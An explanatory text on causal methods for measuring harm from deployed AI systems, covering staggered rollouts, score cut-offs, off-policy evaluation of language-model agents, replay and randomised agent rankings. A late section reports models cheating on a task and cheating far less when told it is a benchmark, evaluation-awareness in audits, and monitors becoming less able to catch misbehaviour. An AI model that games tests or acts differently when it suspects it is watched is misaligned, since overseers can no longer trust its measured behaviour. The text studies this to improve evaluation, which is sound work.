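Many deployers ask about harm only after the AI system is handling every case. They can still create a comparison group by withdrawing the system from a random share of cases or staff. If that is impossible, or they are asking about past harm, they have to look for a comparison in their records.

| Design | Assumption that carries it | Check that can expose a failure | Whom the result describes |
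|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Without the AI, outcomes would have changed equally in teams that got it early and teams still waiting | Compare the teams' trends before either had the AI | Teams that got the AI while others were waiting |
| Score cut-off | Apart from the treatment, nothing that affects outcomes jumps at the cut-off | Look for scores bunched at the cut-off and for differences in recorded traits across it | People close to the cut-off |
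| Adjustment for recorded traits | The records cover everything that affected both who got the AI and the outcome | No direct test, but the groups should not differ on an outcome the AI could not have changed | Kinds of people who sometimes got the AI and sometimes did not |

A deployer can also compare cases that went to lenient or strict staff by chance, as with the loan officers. If it switched everyone over on the same day, with no cut-off and no holdouts, it can only compare outcomes before and after the switch.

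### Staggered rollouts

Suppose the refund company gives the AI to its northern office in the second quarter and to its southern office in the third.

| Failure rate | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| South | 15% | 14% | 10% |

In the second quarter, the failure rate fell by three points in the north and by one point in the south, which did not yet have the AI. The estimated effect of the AI is the difference between those changes, a fall of two points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The offices can have different failure rates, but the estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the AI those rates would have changed by the same amount.

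The company can check whether the gap between the offices was steady in earlier quarters. If the north was already improving by half a point more each quarter than the other office, the assumption looks doubtful. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting the earlier trend in the gap forward, which here would reduce the estimated effect to 1.5 points. A straight-line projection needs two quarters of data from before the rollout, and a third to check that the trend was straight. Data from earlier quarters can't show whether something else changed at the same time as the rollout, such as the northern office getting a better manager in the week the AI arrived.

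Comparing the two offices in the third quarter understates the AI's effect in the south. Failures fell by four points in the south, which had just received the AI, and by three in the north, a difference of one point. Part of the north's improvement came from staff getting better at using the AI. If failures would otherwise have fallen by one point in both offices, the AI's effect in the south was three points. The standard regression for such data mixes biased comparisons like this one with valid ones. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted the Cursor coding tool at different times, warns of this bias and uses a newer estimator designed to avoid it. The safe comparison is with teams that do not yet have the AI, and none remain after the last team switches.

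Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staggered rollout of an AI tool at a large software company. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that customer-support workers could use or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got the tool at different times. The data cover 5,172 workers and show 1,636 of them using the tool.

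Workers with the tool resolved 23.9% more problems per hour when the researchers adjusted only for date and location. But managers chose who got the tool, and the workers they chose were already faster, resolving 2.0 problems per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. When the researchers also adjusted for experience and fixed differences between workers, the estimate fell by more than a third, to 15.2%.

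This design would be biased if managers chose workers who were about to improve, but not if they simply chose fast workers. Productivity rose in the first month with the tool and stayed higher, which fits an effect of the tool better than gradual improvement. The newer estimators gave similar results. When the researchers relied on the date the tool first reached a worker's team, which reduces the influence of managers' choices, the estimated gain rose from 0.30 problems per hour (15%) to 0.55 (about 28%). The tool probably raised productivity, but the size of the gain is less certain than the 15% estimate alone implies.

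The company also sent each chat to whoever was available, so workers with the tool may have taken chats that colleagues would otherwise have handled. This spillover would exaggerate the difference in problems resolved per hour. Average chat length, which is less exposed to spillover, fell by 8.5%.

Average customer satisfaction did not change noticeably, but the quality of the most skilled workers' chats declined slightly. A deployer looking for harm should therefore examine outcomes for those workers' customers separately.

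The company had run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in the control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the tool. With a list of the roughly 25 workers in the control group, they could have checked the whole study against a randomised comparison.

Alibaba later randomised access to a similar assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that workers with access finished chats faster, and that weaker workers gained most, as in the staggered rollout. Alibaba's customers also gave higher ratings, which the software company's customers did not. The trial makes the direction of the earlier result more credible, but it can't confirm the 15% because the tool and the company were different.

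### Score cut-offs

When a system acts on a score, people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but receive different treatment. An analyst can take the cases in a narrow band around the cut-off, fit a line to the outcomes on each side, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. This method, regression discontinuity, works even when a fixed rule treats everyone with the same score the same way, because it compares people with nearly equal scores. It needs outcomes on both sides of the cut-off. A lender can't use it to study repayment, because refused applicants have no loan to repay, but could compare approved and refused applicants' later employment.

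The earlier comparison of Wisconsin pupils on either side of the high-risk cut-off used this method. The state added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each pupil's predicted probability of graduating on time, and labelled the pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk if the result was below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues based their estimate of a five-point gain on 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of that cut-off.

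The researchers found no bunching of scores at the cutoff, which could have meant that someone had adjusted scores to get pupils over it. Attendance, poverty and ethnicity were also similar on both sides. The researchers then varied the width of the band.

| Distance from the cut-off | Pupils | Estimated gain in graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 points | −4.0 to 15.5 |
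| 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |

A wider band makes the estimate more precise but also more dependent on the fitted lines having the right shape. The researchers consider the results consistent, and every interval includes zero. But the estimate more than halves from the narrowest band to the widest, so the five-point figure deserves little weight on its own.

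The estimate applies to less than 1% of the roughly 215,000 pupils in the data. A pupil with a 30% chance of graduating might gain far more from the label, or nothing.

The study also compares a high-risk label with a moderate-risk one, not a warning system with no warning system. Schools could see the scores as well as the labels. A counsellor who went by the scores would treat two pupils just either side of the cut-off alike, so the study would find no effect even if the system helped both. The study could also overstate the benefit. If a counsellor has time for only one of the two, helping the pupil labelled high-risk may leave the other worse off, and the measured difference between them would include that loss as well as the first pupil's gain.

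Liu and colleagues point out that the state did not systematically record how schools responded to the scores. A small effect could therefore mean that the help was ineffective or that few pupils received any. Recording the help given on both sides of the cut-off would have distinguished the two.

### Adjustment for recorded traits

Without staggered dates or a cut-off, the remaining option is to compare users of the system with similar non-users. This requires a period when some people or staff used it and others did not. Their reasons are the main difficulty, as they are when users choose which language model to give a task. The procedure has four steps:

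1. List everything that could have influenced both the use of the system and the outcome, and collect records of it from before the system acted.
2. Estimate each case's propensity to get the system, and drop the kinds of case that almost always or almost never got it.
3. Model the outcome with and without the system, and combine these predictions with the propensities in a doubly robust estimate.
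4. Choose the models by how well they predict cases they were not fitted to, then repeat with different random splits of the data and average the results.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tested this approach against an experiment. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. In a separate sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% of users had switched it on themselves. They didn't describe the feature as an AI system, but the problem is the same because people who try new software differ from those who don't.

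The researchers looked first at a general measure of device performance, whose details Microsoft has masked.

| Estimate of the feature's effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Users who opted in, compared with the rest | 1.208 |
| Same comparison after dropping devices very unlikely to opt in | 0.552 |
| Doubly robust estimate on the remaining devices | 0.206 |
| Randomised experiment, adjusted and restricted to similar devices | 0.210 |

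The raw comparison was almost six times too large, and careful adjustment removed nearly all the error. The close match is partly luck, since the experiment's 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.36.

The experiment may also be a weaker benchmark than it appears. Devices in its treatment group were in use for 8% longer than those in the control group. With about 11,500 treated devices, chance would almost never produce this imbalance, although Young and Dillon accept it as small by the usual rule of thumb. Perhaps the feature reached only devices that were switched on. Without adjustment, the experimental difference for similar devices was 0.309, so the two matching figures both depend on adjusting for much the same traits.

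The researchers tried five methods: linear regression, separate outcome models, matching, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator. On the full sample, only the doubly robust estimator gave an interval that included the experimental result. After the researchers dropped the devices that were very unlikely to opt in, about a third of the sample, all five methods did. Good settings for the underlying models mattered as much as dropping these devices. The worst-fitting models left as much bias as the raw comparison, and one flexible model with default settings gave an estimate of −55.

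No method accurately estimated the feature's effect on the outcome it was meant to change. The best estimates were that the feature reduced the outcome's probability by 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. All the methods overestimated the reduction, which suggests that they lacked the same information. The data still ranked groups of devices correctly by the size of the effect. Adjusted estimates may therefore help a deployer decide which group to investigate first, even when they can't show how much harm that group suffered.

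The choice of comparison group can matter more than the method. Young and Dillon also reanalysed a well-known job-training trial, replacing its control group with people from national surveys. With one survey, four methods gave gains between $1,100 and $2,400, close to the trial's $1,761. With another, three methods gave gains of about $1,000 and matching gave a loss of $1,300.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

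Nobody can prove that the records are complete, but an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose the refund company adjusts for difficulty and finds that the AI fails on 10% of requests and staff on 14%. Supervisors may also have sent angry customers to staff without recording it. If anger raises the failure rate equally for the AI and for staff, the distortion is:

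distortion = rise in failures caused by anger × difference in the share of angry customers

If angry customers' requests fail 20 percentage points more often than others, and make up 30% of the staff's cases but only 10% of the AI's, that difference alone would make the AI look 4 points better (20 × 0.2), which would explain its whole advantage.

To judge whether this is plausible, the company can compare anger with difficulty, which it did record. In the original refund example, hard requests failed 15 points more often and made up 80% of the staff's cases but 20% of the AI's. This distorted the comparison by 15 × 0.6 = 9 points. A hidden cause with less than half that effect could therefore erase the four-point advantage. If the AI must prevent at least two failures per hundred requests to justify its cost, a distortion of more than two points would change the decision.

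Young and Dillon use a more general formula:

possible bias ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

Here C_Y measures how much the hidden cause would improve predictions of the outcome, and C_D measures how much it would improve predictions of who gets the system. ρ is the correlation between those two influences, and S converts the result into the outcome's units. The researchers set ρ at 0.5 and calculated how much of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the use of the feature a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

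The test gave 1.31% for general performance, where the estimate was right, and 74.8% for the targeted outcome, where it was wrong. An auditor who relied on the test would have doubted the general performance estimate and trusted the one for the targeted outcome.

The test checks only whether the true effect could be zero. The feature's effect on the targeted outcome was so large that only a very strong hidden cause could eliminate it, but a much weaker one could turn a true 43% into an estimated 54%. The effect on general performance was so small that almost any hidden cause could cancel it. An auditor should therefore test the estimate against the smallest effect that would change the decision. It also helps to check how well the recorded traits predict the outcome. Among devices with the feature, they predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.54), a sign that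 something important was missing. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) provides similar calculations for staggered rollouts.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can be just as damaging, especially for claims about fairness. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 records from a hospital whose model flags patients for extra care. In a minority group of 200, the records show that 50 later fell seriously ill and that the model had flagged 40 of them, or 80%. Errors in at most 2% of the hospital's records could put the true share anywhere from 0%, if the 40 flagged patients were not really ill, to 100%, if the ten unflagged patients were not.

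*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation. The analyst describes how the data might differ from the truth and limits how large the difference can be. Software then finds the largest and smallest values of the fairness measure consistent with those assumptions. Using a standard income dataset, the paper examines a model trained to have similar error rates in two groups. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and 5% of people missing, the possible gap in error rates reached its mathematical maximum.

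That is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do most damage, but the underlying problems are common. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers use to test fairness, looking for poorly measured outcomes, people missing from the data, and other policies, such as interest rates, that affect the outcome. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The most robust measure was the gap in how often each group receives a given decision, which doesn't depend on recorded outcomes but also can't show whether the decisions were right.

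Further assumptions narrow the range, sometimes dramatically. Data on reoffending, for example, omit many offences because nobody is caught. Suppose that everyone recorded as reoffending really did so, and that within each group a reoffender's chance of being caught is unrelated to the model's prediction. Then the measured share of reoffenders that the model misses is exactly right, no matter how many are never caught. But the second assumption may be false, because police may watch some people more closely for the same reasons that the model rates them as risky. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend first calculating the range with as few assumptions as possible, so that readers can see how much of the final answer comes from the data and how much from the analyst's assumptions.

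## Estimating an AI agent's effect from logs and replays

Off-policy evaluation needs some randomness in the recorded actions. Agents built on language models have plenty, because they usually choose their words partly at random. But a deployer still can't reweight an old agent's logs to estimate how a new agent would have performed, the way it can with one-step decisions, because an agent acts many times on each task and the weights become useless over that many steps.

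### Why the weights collapse

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its observations, messages and tool calls on one task. The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

w₁ is the new agent's probability of taking the first recorded action divided by the old agent's probability of taking it, and the ratios for later steps, up to the last step T, are defined the same way. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 50 steps, the trajectory's weight is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The weights must still average about one, so a few rare trajectories have very large weights, and the estimate depends on whether the log contains any of them.

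Suppose that at every step the old agent chooses between two tools with equal probability, while the new agent chooses the first tool 66% of the time. The ratio of the new agent's probability to the old agent's is then 1.32 for the first tool and 0.68 for the second, and its average square is about 1.1. A trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios, so over 100 independent steps the average squared weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000. The estimate's variance is roughly 14,000 times what it would be from running the new agent the same number of times. A log of a million trajectories would therefore give an estimate about as precise as 70 runs of the new agent.

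Real agents differ far more than this because each action is text, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared pairs of agents on four benchmarks and found that the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Self-normalising the weights doesn't help much, because the estimate may then depend almost entirely on one trajectory.

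Many deployers can't calculate the weights because they use a commercial model through an interface that often returns text without the probabilities the model assigned to it. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model.

### Matching responses by meaning

Two replies that grant a refund in different words should have much the same effect on a customer, but importance weighting treats them as unrelated actions. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, compare replies by meaning instead. Their method needs no probabilities. It starts with replies from the old model that people have graded, and a larger set of ungraded replies from the new one. A "judge", which is another language model or a group of them, grades both sets. The estimate is the judge's average grade for the new model, corrected for the judge's errors on the old model's replies:

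estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new replyⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ [g(old replyᵢ) − ĝ(old replyᵢ)]

Here g is the human grade, ĝ is the judge's grade and N is the number of new replies. This is the doubly robust estimator with a different kind of weight.

Finding the weights starts with an embedding model, which turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Optimal transport then weights the old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. In its basic form, each new reply's share of the weight goes to the nearest graded old reply. Xiang and colleagues add some smoothing, which spreads each share over several nearby old replies. The weights always add up to one, so the correction cannot grow without limit or shrink to zero.

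Suppose people have graded 100 replies from the old model, 80 brief and 20 detailed. The judge is accurate on brief replies but rates detailed ones a point too high. The new model writes detailed replies 70% of the time, and the judge gives its replies an average score of 4.2. The judge's average error on the graded replies is 0.2, so an unweighted correction gives 4.0. Matching by meaning gives the detailed replies 70% of the weight, which raises the correction to 0.7 and gives the correct estimate, 3.5.

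Xiang and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between answers from two models. They estimated how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat a pool of opponents, using human judgements of other models' answers.

| Method | Average error, GPT-4 (points) | Average error, GPT-3.5 Turbo (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 8.8 | 6.5 |
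| Unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| One large judge model, no correction | 15.3 | 22.8 |

The first two methods used weights estimated by a classifier, because the true probabilities were unavailable. OTROPE did best even though its judges were small models. On a second benchmark its errors were larger, between 7 and 10 points, and its lead over the next-best method was only 2 to 3 points. Errors of this size may be acceptable for finding out which of two models people prefer, but they are far too large for measuring a harm that affects 2% of cases.

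The method assumes that the log contains graded replies similar in meaning to every kind of new reply, and that the judge's errors change gradually as the meaning changes. The second assumption may fail because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two texts that differ only by a negation can have similar embeddings but very different consequences. For example, "Your refund is approved" and "your refund is not approved" might have similar embeddings. In a tool call, one extra digit can turn a payment of $50 into one of $500.

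Grading more replies may not reduce OTROPE's error much. Its theoretical error bound depends on how many independent ways the replies vary. If they vary in five independent ways, halving the bound could take 32 times as many graded replies, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. OTROPE also evaluates only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to later work.

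### Simulating the environment

To evaluate a new agent over many steps, an analyst needs to know how the customer, website or database would have responded to actions that the old agent never took. Liu and colleagues train a simulator, called a world model, on the old agent's trajectories. At each step, the new agent acts on a simulated observation, and the simulator predicts the reward and the next observation. This repeats until the task ends. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs, without importance weights.

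Most simulators of this kind write each observation one token at a time, so an early mistake can distort everything after it. The new simulator, ADWM, represents an observation as a list of numbers and generates the whole list together, by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Three things steer this process:

- which observations usually come next in the log
- which action the agent has just taken
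- how likely the new agent's later actions would be after each possible observation

The last of these is questionable because, once an agent has sent a message, the customer's reply doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards. A simulator that favours replies suited to the agent's habits may make the task easier than it is. Favouring such replies does seem to help rank agents, though, since removing that preference lowered the rank correlation on a shopping benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30.

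The benchmarks covered shopping, answering questions from documents, science experiments and household chores, all in text. The researchers created agents of varying quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They ran these agents on the real benchmarks and compared the true ranking with the simulator's. Across six comparisons, ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 means the same order. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain weighting −0.61, even though the researchers gave these three methods the old model's probabilities.

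This test is easier than it sounds, because anyone could guess without any data that an agent does worse when more of its actions are random. Most comparisons also involved only five agents, so the correlations are very uncertain. For one household-chores comparison, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. On the science benchmark, self-normalised weighting scored 0.97, higher than ADWM's 0.82. Liu and colleagues call such results spurious, because many of the weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero and produced ties. If a broken method can score 0.97 by accident, a high score on the same test is also weak evidence that ADWM works.

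Rank correlation also does not measure the size of a simulator's errors. A simulator that overestimated every agent's success rate by 20 percentage points could still have a perfect rank correlation. A deployer could use ADWM to choose which candidates to test live, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it has not been shown to estimate how many people an agent would harm.

ADWM also requires access to the new model's internals. It feeds the model lists of numbers in place of words and calculates how small changes in those numbers affect the probabilities of the model's actions. A company that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface cannot do either step.

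### A small experiment plus replay

Confounding returns when people choose which model to use. A programmer might save the strongest assistant for the hardest bugs, which would make it look worse in the log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, divide the evaluation into two questions: what would each model have written, and what outcome would that text have led to? Replay, which means running each model on stored inputs, answers the first. A small experiment that assigns models at random answers the second. Their theorem states that, under five assumptions:

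value of model a for input x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces in replay

Here r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when a model responded to input x with output m.

Suppose caseworkers at a city office use two models to write letters asking tenants for missing documents. A letter succeeds if the documents arrive on time. In the log, 78% of model B's letters succeed, compared with 70% of model A's. But caseworkers tend to use A for the tenants who are struggling most, and they don't record which tenants those are. The office then assigns the models at random for 200 letters and replays both models on thousands of stored cases.

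| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear letters, from replay | 90% | 60% |
| Confusing letters, from replay | 10% | 40% |
| Estimated success rate | 77% | 68% |

In the experiment, 80% of clear letters and 50% of confusing ones succeed, whichever model wrote them. Model A's success rate is therefore 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%, and the same calculation gives 68% for B. Model A is better by nine percentage points, although B looked better in the log.

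The experiment alone could have answered this question, because it randomised the same two models, but replay makes the answer more precise. Comparing the two groups of 100 letters would give a 95% interval for A's advantage of about −3 to 21 points. With replay, the office can use all 200 letters to measure how much clarity affects the outcome, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 14 points. This gain depends on clarity being the only feature of a letter that affects the outcome. In practice, an analyst has to model which features of a text affect the outcome, and leaving one out can bias the result.

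The theorem covers only models included in the experiment. The same reasoning should apply to a later model whose letters resemble theirs, which would help a deployer that upgrades often.

| Assumption | What it means for the letters | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model in the experiment | A lottery picks A or B | Caseworkers overrule the lottery for difficult tenants |
| Valid replay | Models write the same kinds of letter in replay as in real use, and the experiment includes such letters | The provider has changed the model |
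| Stable outcomes | A given letter would affect a given tenant in the same way in the log, the experiment and later use | The office changes the deadline |
| No hidden influence on the output | Nothing about the tenant affects the letter except through the stored inputs and the choice of model | The tenant replies and the model writes again |
| Same population | The experiment covers the kinds of case that the office wants to know about | Only one district takes part |

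For replay to be accurate, the model must also affect the outcome only through its text. If A takes a day longer than B to produce a letter, replay will miss the effect of the delay.

The assumption of no hidden influence limits the theorem to single-round generation. Suppose the agent chats with the tenant instead of sending one letter. An anxious tenant will answer the first message differently from a calm one, and the agent's second message will depend on that answer. Her anxiety then affects both what the agent writes and whether the documents arrive. Storing the whole chat doesn't solve the problem, because she was answering the old agent's questions. Jin and Syrgkanis say the assumption generally fails in repeated or adaptive interactions.

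The theorem can still apply to some agents. If a coding agent works alone in a saved copy of a project, nobody responds to it while it works, so an analyst can treat the finished code as a single output. Jin and Syrgkanis do this in one of their benchmarks.

### What the log adds

In this design, the comparison is valid without the confounded log. The office can use the log only to reduce estimation error, for example by estimating which features of a letter tend to go with success, and can then correct those estimates with the experiment.

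Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, which a language model graded. They simulated the log and the experiment, then measured how much quality each method lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, by recommending a model that was not the best. With 2,000 log records and only 20 randomised outcomes, adding the log to the experiment cut the loss from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. The confounding in this test seems to have been mild, because the log alone did as well as the best combination.

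The log was less useful when the researchers redefined success so that almost only excellent summaries qualified. Averaged over four sample-size settings, the loss was 0.0376 with the experiment alone and 0.0423 with the best combination from the previous test. Many harms are similarly all-or-nothing, so a large log may not make up for a small experiment.

### With and without one component

Replay can also test part of an agent, such as a tool, a safety filter or a set of instructions. An evaluator runs the agent twice on each task, with and without that part, and compares the results. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested "skills", which are short documents that tell an agent how to handle a certain kind of work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a relevant skill and once without.

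The skills raised the average test pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and on 45 of the tasks the rate didn't change. But they changed the agent's behaviour a good deal. Software that compared the paired trajectories found 522 instances of five patterns, such as copying text from the skill into code where it didn't belong, or creating files nobody had asked for. The agent also used 1.9 times as many tokens on average with the skill. Most of the patterns occurred on tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without help, so the pass rate had little room to rise.

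However, counting changes in behaviour does not measure harm. The only task on which a skill lowered the pass rate, from 100% to 80%, triggered none of the five patterns. The skill's last instruction was to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there without doing its usual checks.

It is also unclear how many of the 522 instances the skills caused. Two runs of the same agent would differ even without a skill, just as replacing the tenants' model with an identical copy changed some outcomes by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran each condition once and call their comparison descriptive, not causal. Running the agent twice without the skill would have shown how many of the patterns appear anyway. To estimate harm, an evaluator should repeat each task several times in each condition and compare the failure rates.

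Reusing the agent's random numbers can remove some of the noise. A model can choose each token by adding a random number to each candidate's log probability and picking the candidate with the highest total. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) store these numbers and reuse them after changing the user's instruction. Any difference between the two runs then comes from the changed instruction and its effects, not from a new random draw.

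The researchers tested this method on an agent that configures a mobile network, with a simulator in place of the real network. The method has to infer the simulator's randomness from the original run. Its error in reconstructing network speed under a different instruction was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the "real" network. But that network was also a simulation, and the test simulator was a simplified version of it. The researchers could also find the true answer by reusing the network's random seed, which no deployer can do with customers.

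### What replay can't reproduce

Coding tasks suit replay because the saved project responds to a new agent's actions as it would have to the old one's. But if a new refund agent asks a customer for a photograph of the damaged item and the old agent never did, the log doesn't show whether the customer would have sent it, complained or given up.

The evaluator could stop the replay at the first departure from the log. But if the new agent departs at 10% of steps, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of replays will get through 20 steps. Those are the cases where the two agents behave alike, so they are the least useful for measuring how the agents differ. The evaluator could instead have a language model play the customer. The results would then depend on how well that model imitates real customers, especially the confused or angry ones whom an agent is most likely to harm. Even a perfect simulation of the conversation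 would leave out later consequences, such as a customer missing a bill because her refund never arrived.

### When the agent recognises a test

A replay may also change the agent's behaviour, because old dates or a payment system that never moves money could reveal that the task isn't real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

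Recognizing a test can also make an agent look safer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave two of Anthropic's models a task they could complete by cheating. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
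|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats less in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Comparing two versions under the same test conditions therefore doesn't cancel the bias, because the versions may react differently to the test. A correction measured on one version may also be badly wrong for the next. These results come from one task, and the author calls them very tentative.

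In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice by the model. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

If an evaluator reads the agent's reasoning and discards the replays in which it suspected a test, the remaining tasks will be unrepresentative, and the evaluator will miss any suspicion that the agent didn't write down. Reading the reasoning may also become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in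 AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A better check is to replay the current agent on tasks it has already handled in real use. If it failed on 6% of the real tasks but fails on only 3% of the replays, replay understates this agent's failures. The check covers errors that arise because the agent recognizes the test or because the simulated environment responds unrealistically, but evaluators have to repeat it for each new version once that version has handled some real tasks.

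### The outcome without an agent

All of these methods compare one model or configuration with another, so they don't show what would have happened without an agent. Suppose the old refund agent wrongly refuses 9% of valid requests, the new one refuses 7%, and staff alone would refuse 4%. A perfect replay would show that the new agent is two points better than the old one, but not that it wrongly refuses three more valid requests in every hundred than staff would.

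Removing a component, such as a skill or a filter, doesn't provide this baseline either, because the results still come from an agent. The company could ask its staff to answer stored requests, but the staff would know that no customer was waiting, and nobody would reply to their questions. As with one-step decisions, the company needs real cases that staff handled alone.

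## Randomising parts of a running agent

A deployer can avoid many problems of logs and replays by randomising parts of an agent while it serves real customers. The deployer knows the probabilities it sets for these random choices, whereas the probabilities behind an agent's wording are tiny and often unknown. The deployer can randomise once per session, for example to choose which model the agent uses, or many times within a trajectory, for example to decide whether a person checks the agent's next step.

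### One draw per session

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for the public, launched a ranking called Agent Arena in June 2026. People use Arena's agent for their own work, such as writing code or analysing finances. Each session is randomly assigned an orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, and users don't learn which model they have. In one week, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks, with about 16.5 tool calls per session.

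Arena defines the effect of a model by comparing it with a baseline mix of models:

effect of model k = E[Y(k)] − Σⱼ q(j) E[Y(j)]

Y(k) is the outcome of a session when model k runs it, and q(j) is model j's share of the baseline. These shares are usually equal. Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. With equal shares, the baseline is 60%, so the first model scores +10 percentage points.

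If Arena sends half of its sessions to the first model and a quarter to each of the others, a plain average over sessions gives 62.5%. Arena therefore uses the self-normalised estimator described earlier, which brings the average back to 60%. It also gives recent sessions extra weight, because the models and the users' tasks keep changing.

If a fourth model joins and completes 80% of tasks, the baseline rises to 65% and the first model's score falls to +5, although it works as well as before. More importantly for measuring harm, the baseline doesn't include users working without an agent, so some agents would still have positive scores even if every agent left its users worse off than working unaided.

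The outcomes are signals that Arena extracts from each session. It began with five and has since changed most of them. (Bash, which appears in one of the names, is a program that runs typed commands on a computer.)

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Renamed Task Completion |
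| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints | Kept |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it | Covers every reply that Arena can judge |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after one failed | Counts failures per command, under the name Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer among the signals |

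Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the old versions of steerability and bash recovery gave no credit to models that made no mistakes. If one model makes 100 mistakes and fixes 90, while another makes 10 and fixes 6, the first has the better repair rate (90% against 60%) but leaves more mistakes unrepaired (10 against 4). Randomly assigning models to sessions makes two models comparable across all their sessions, but not across only the sessions with mistakes, because the models themselves affect which sessions those are.

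Users who give up may also close the page without leaving a click or comment, so the data could be missing some of the worst sessions of an agent that drives people away. A deployer that copies this design should report how often each model's users leave without giving feedback.

Random assignment can't correct biased measurement either. Arena now uses a language model to judge whether a bash command failed, because its earlier rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. But in separate research, Arena found that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If a judge scores one model more leniently than another, the resulting error is indistinguishable from a difference in performance.

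According to Arena, the system may also switch a session to another model when a response is likely to fail and break it. Such a session should still count towards the model it was originally assigned at random, as in any intention-to-treat analysis. Otherwise that model's results would exclude sessions it was likely to break, and would look better than they should.

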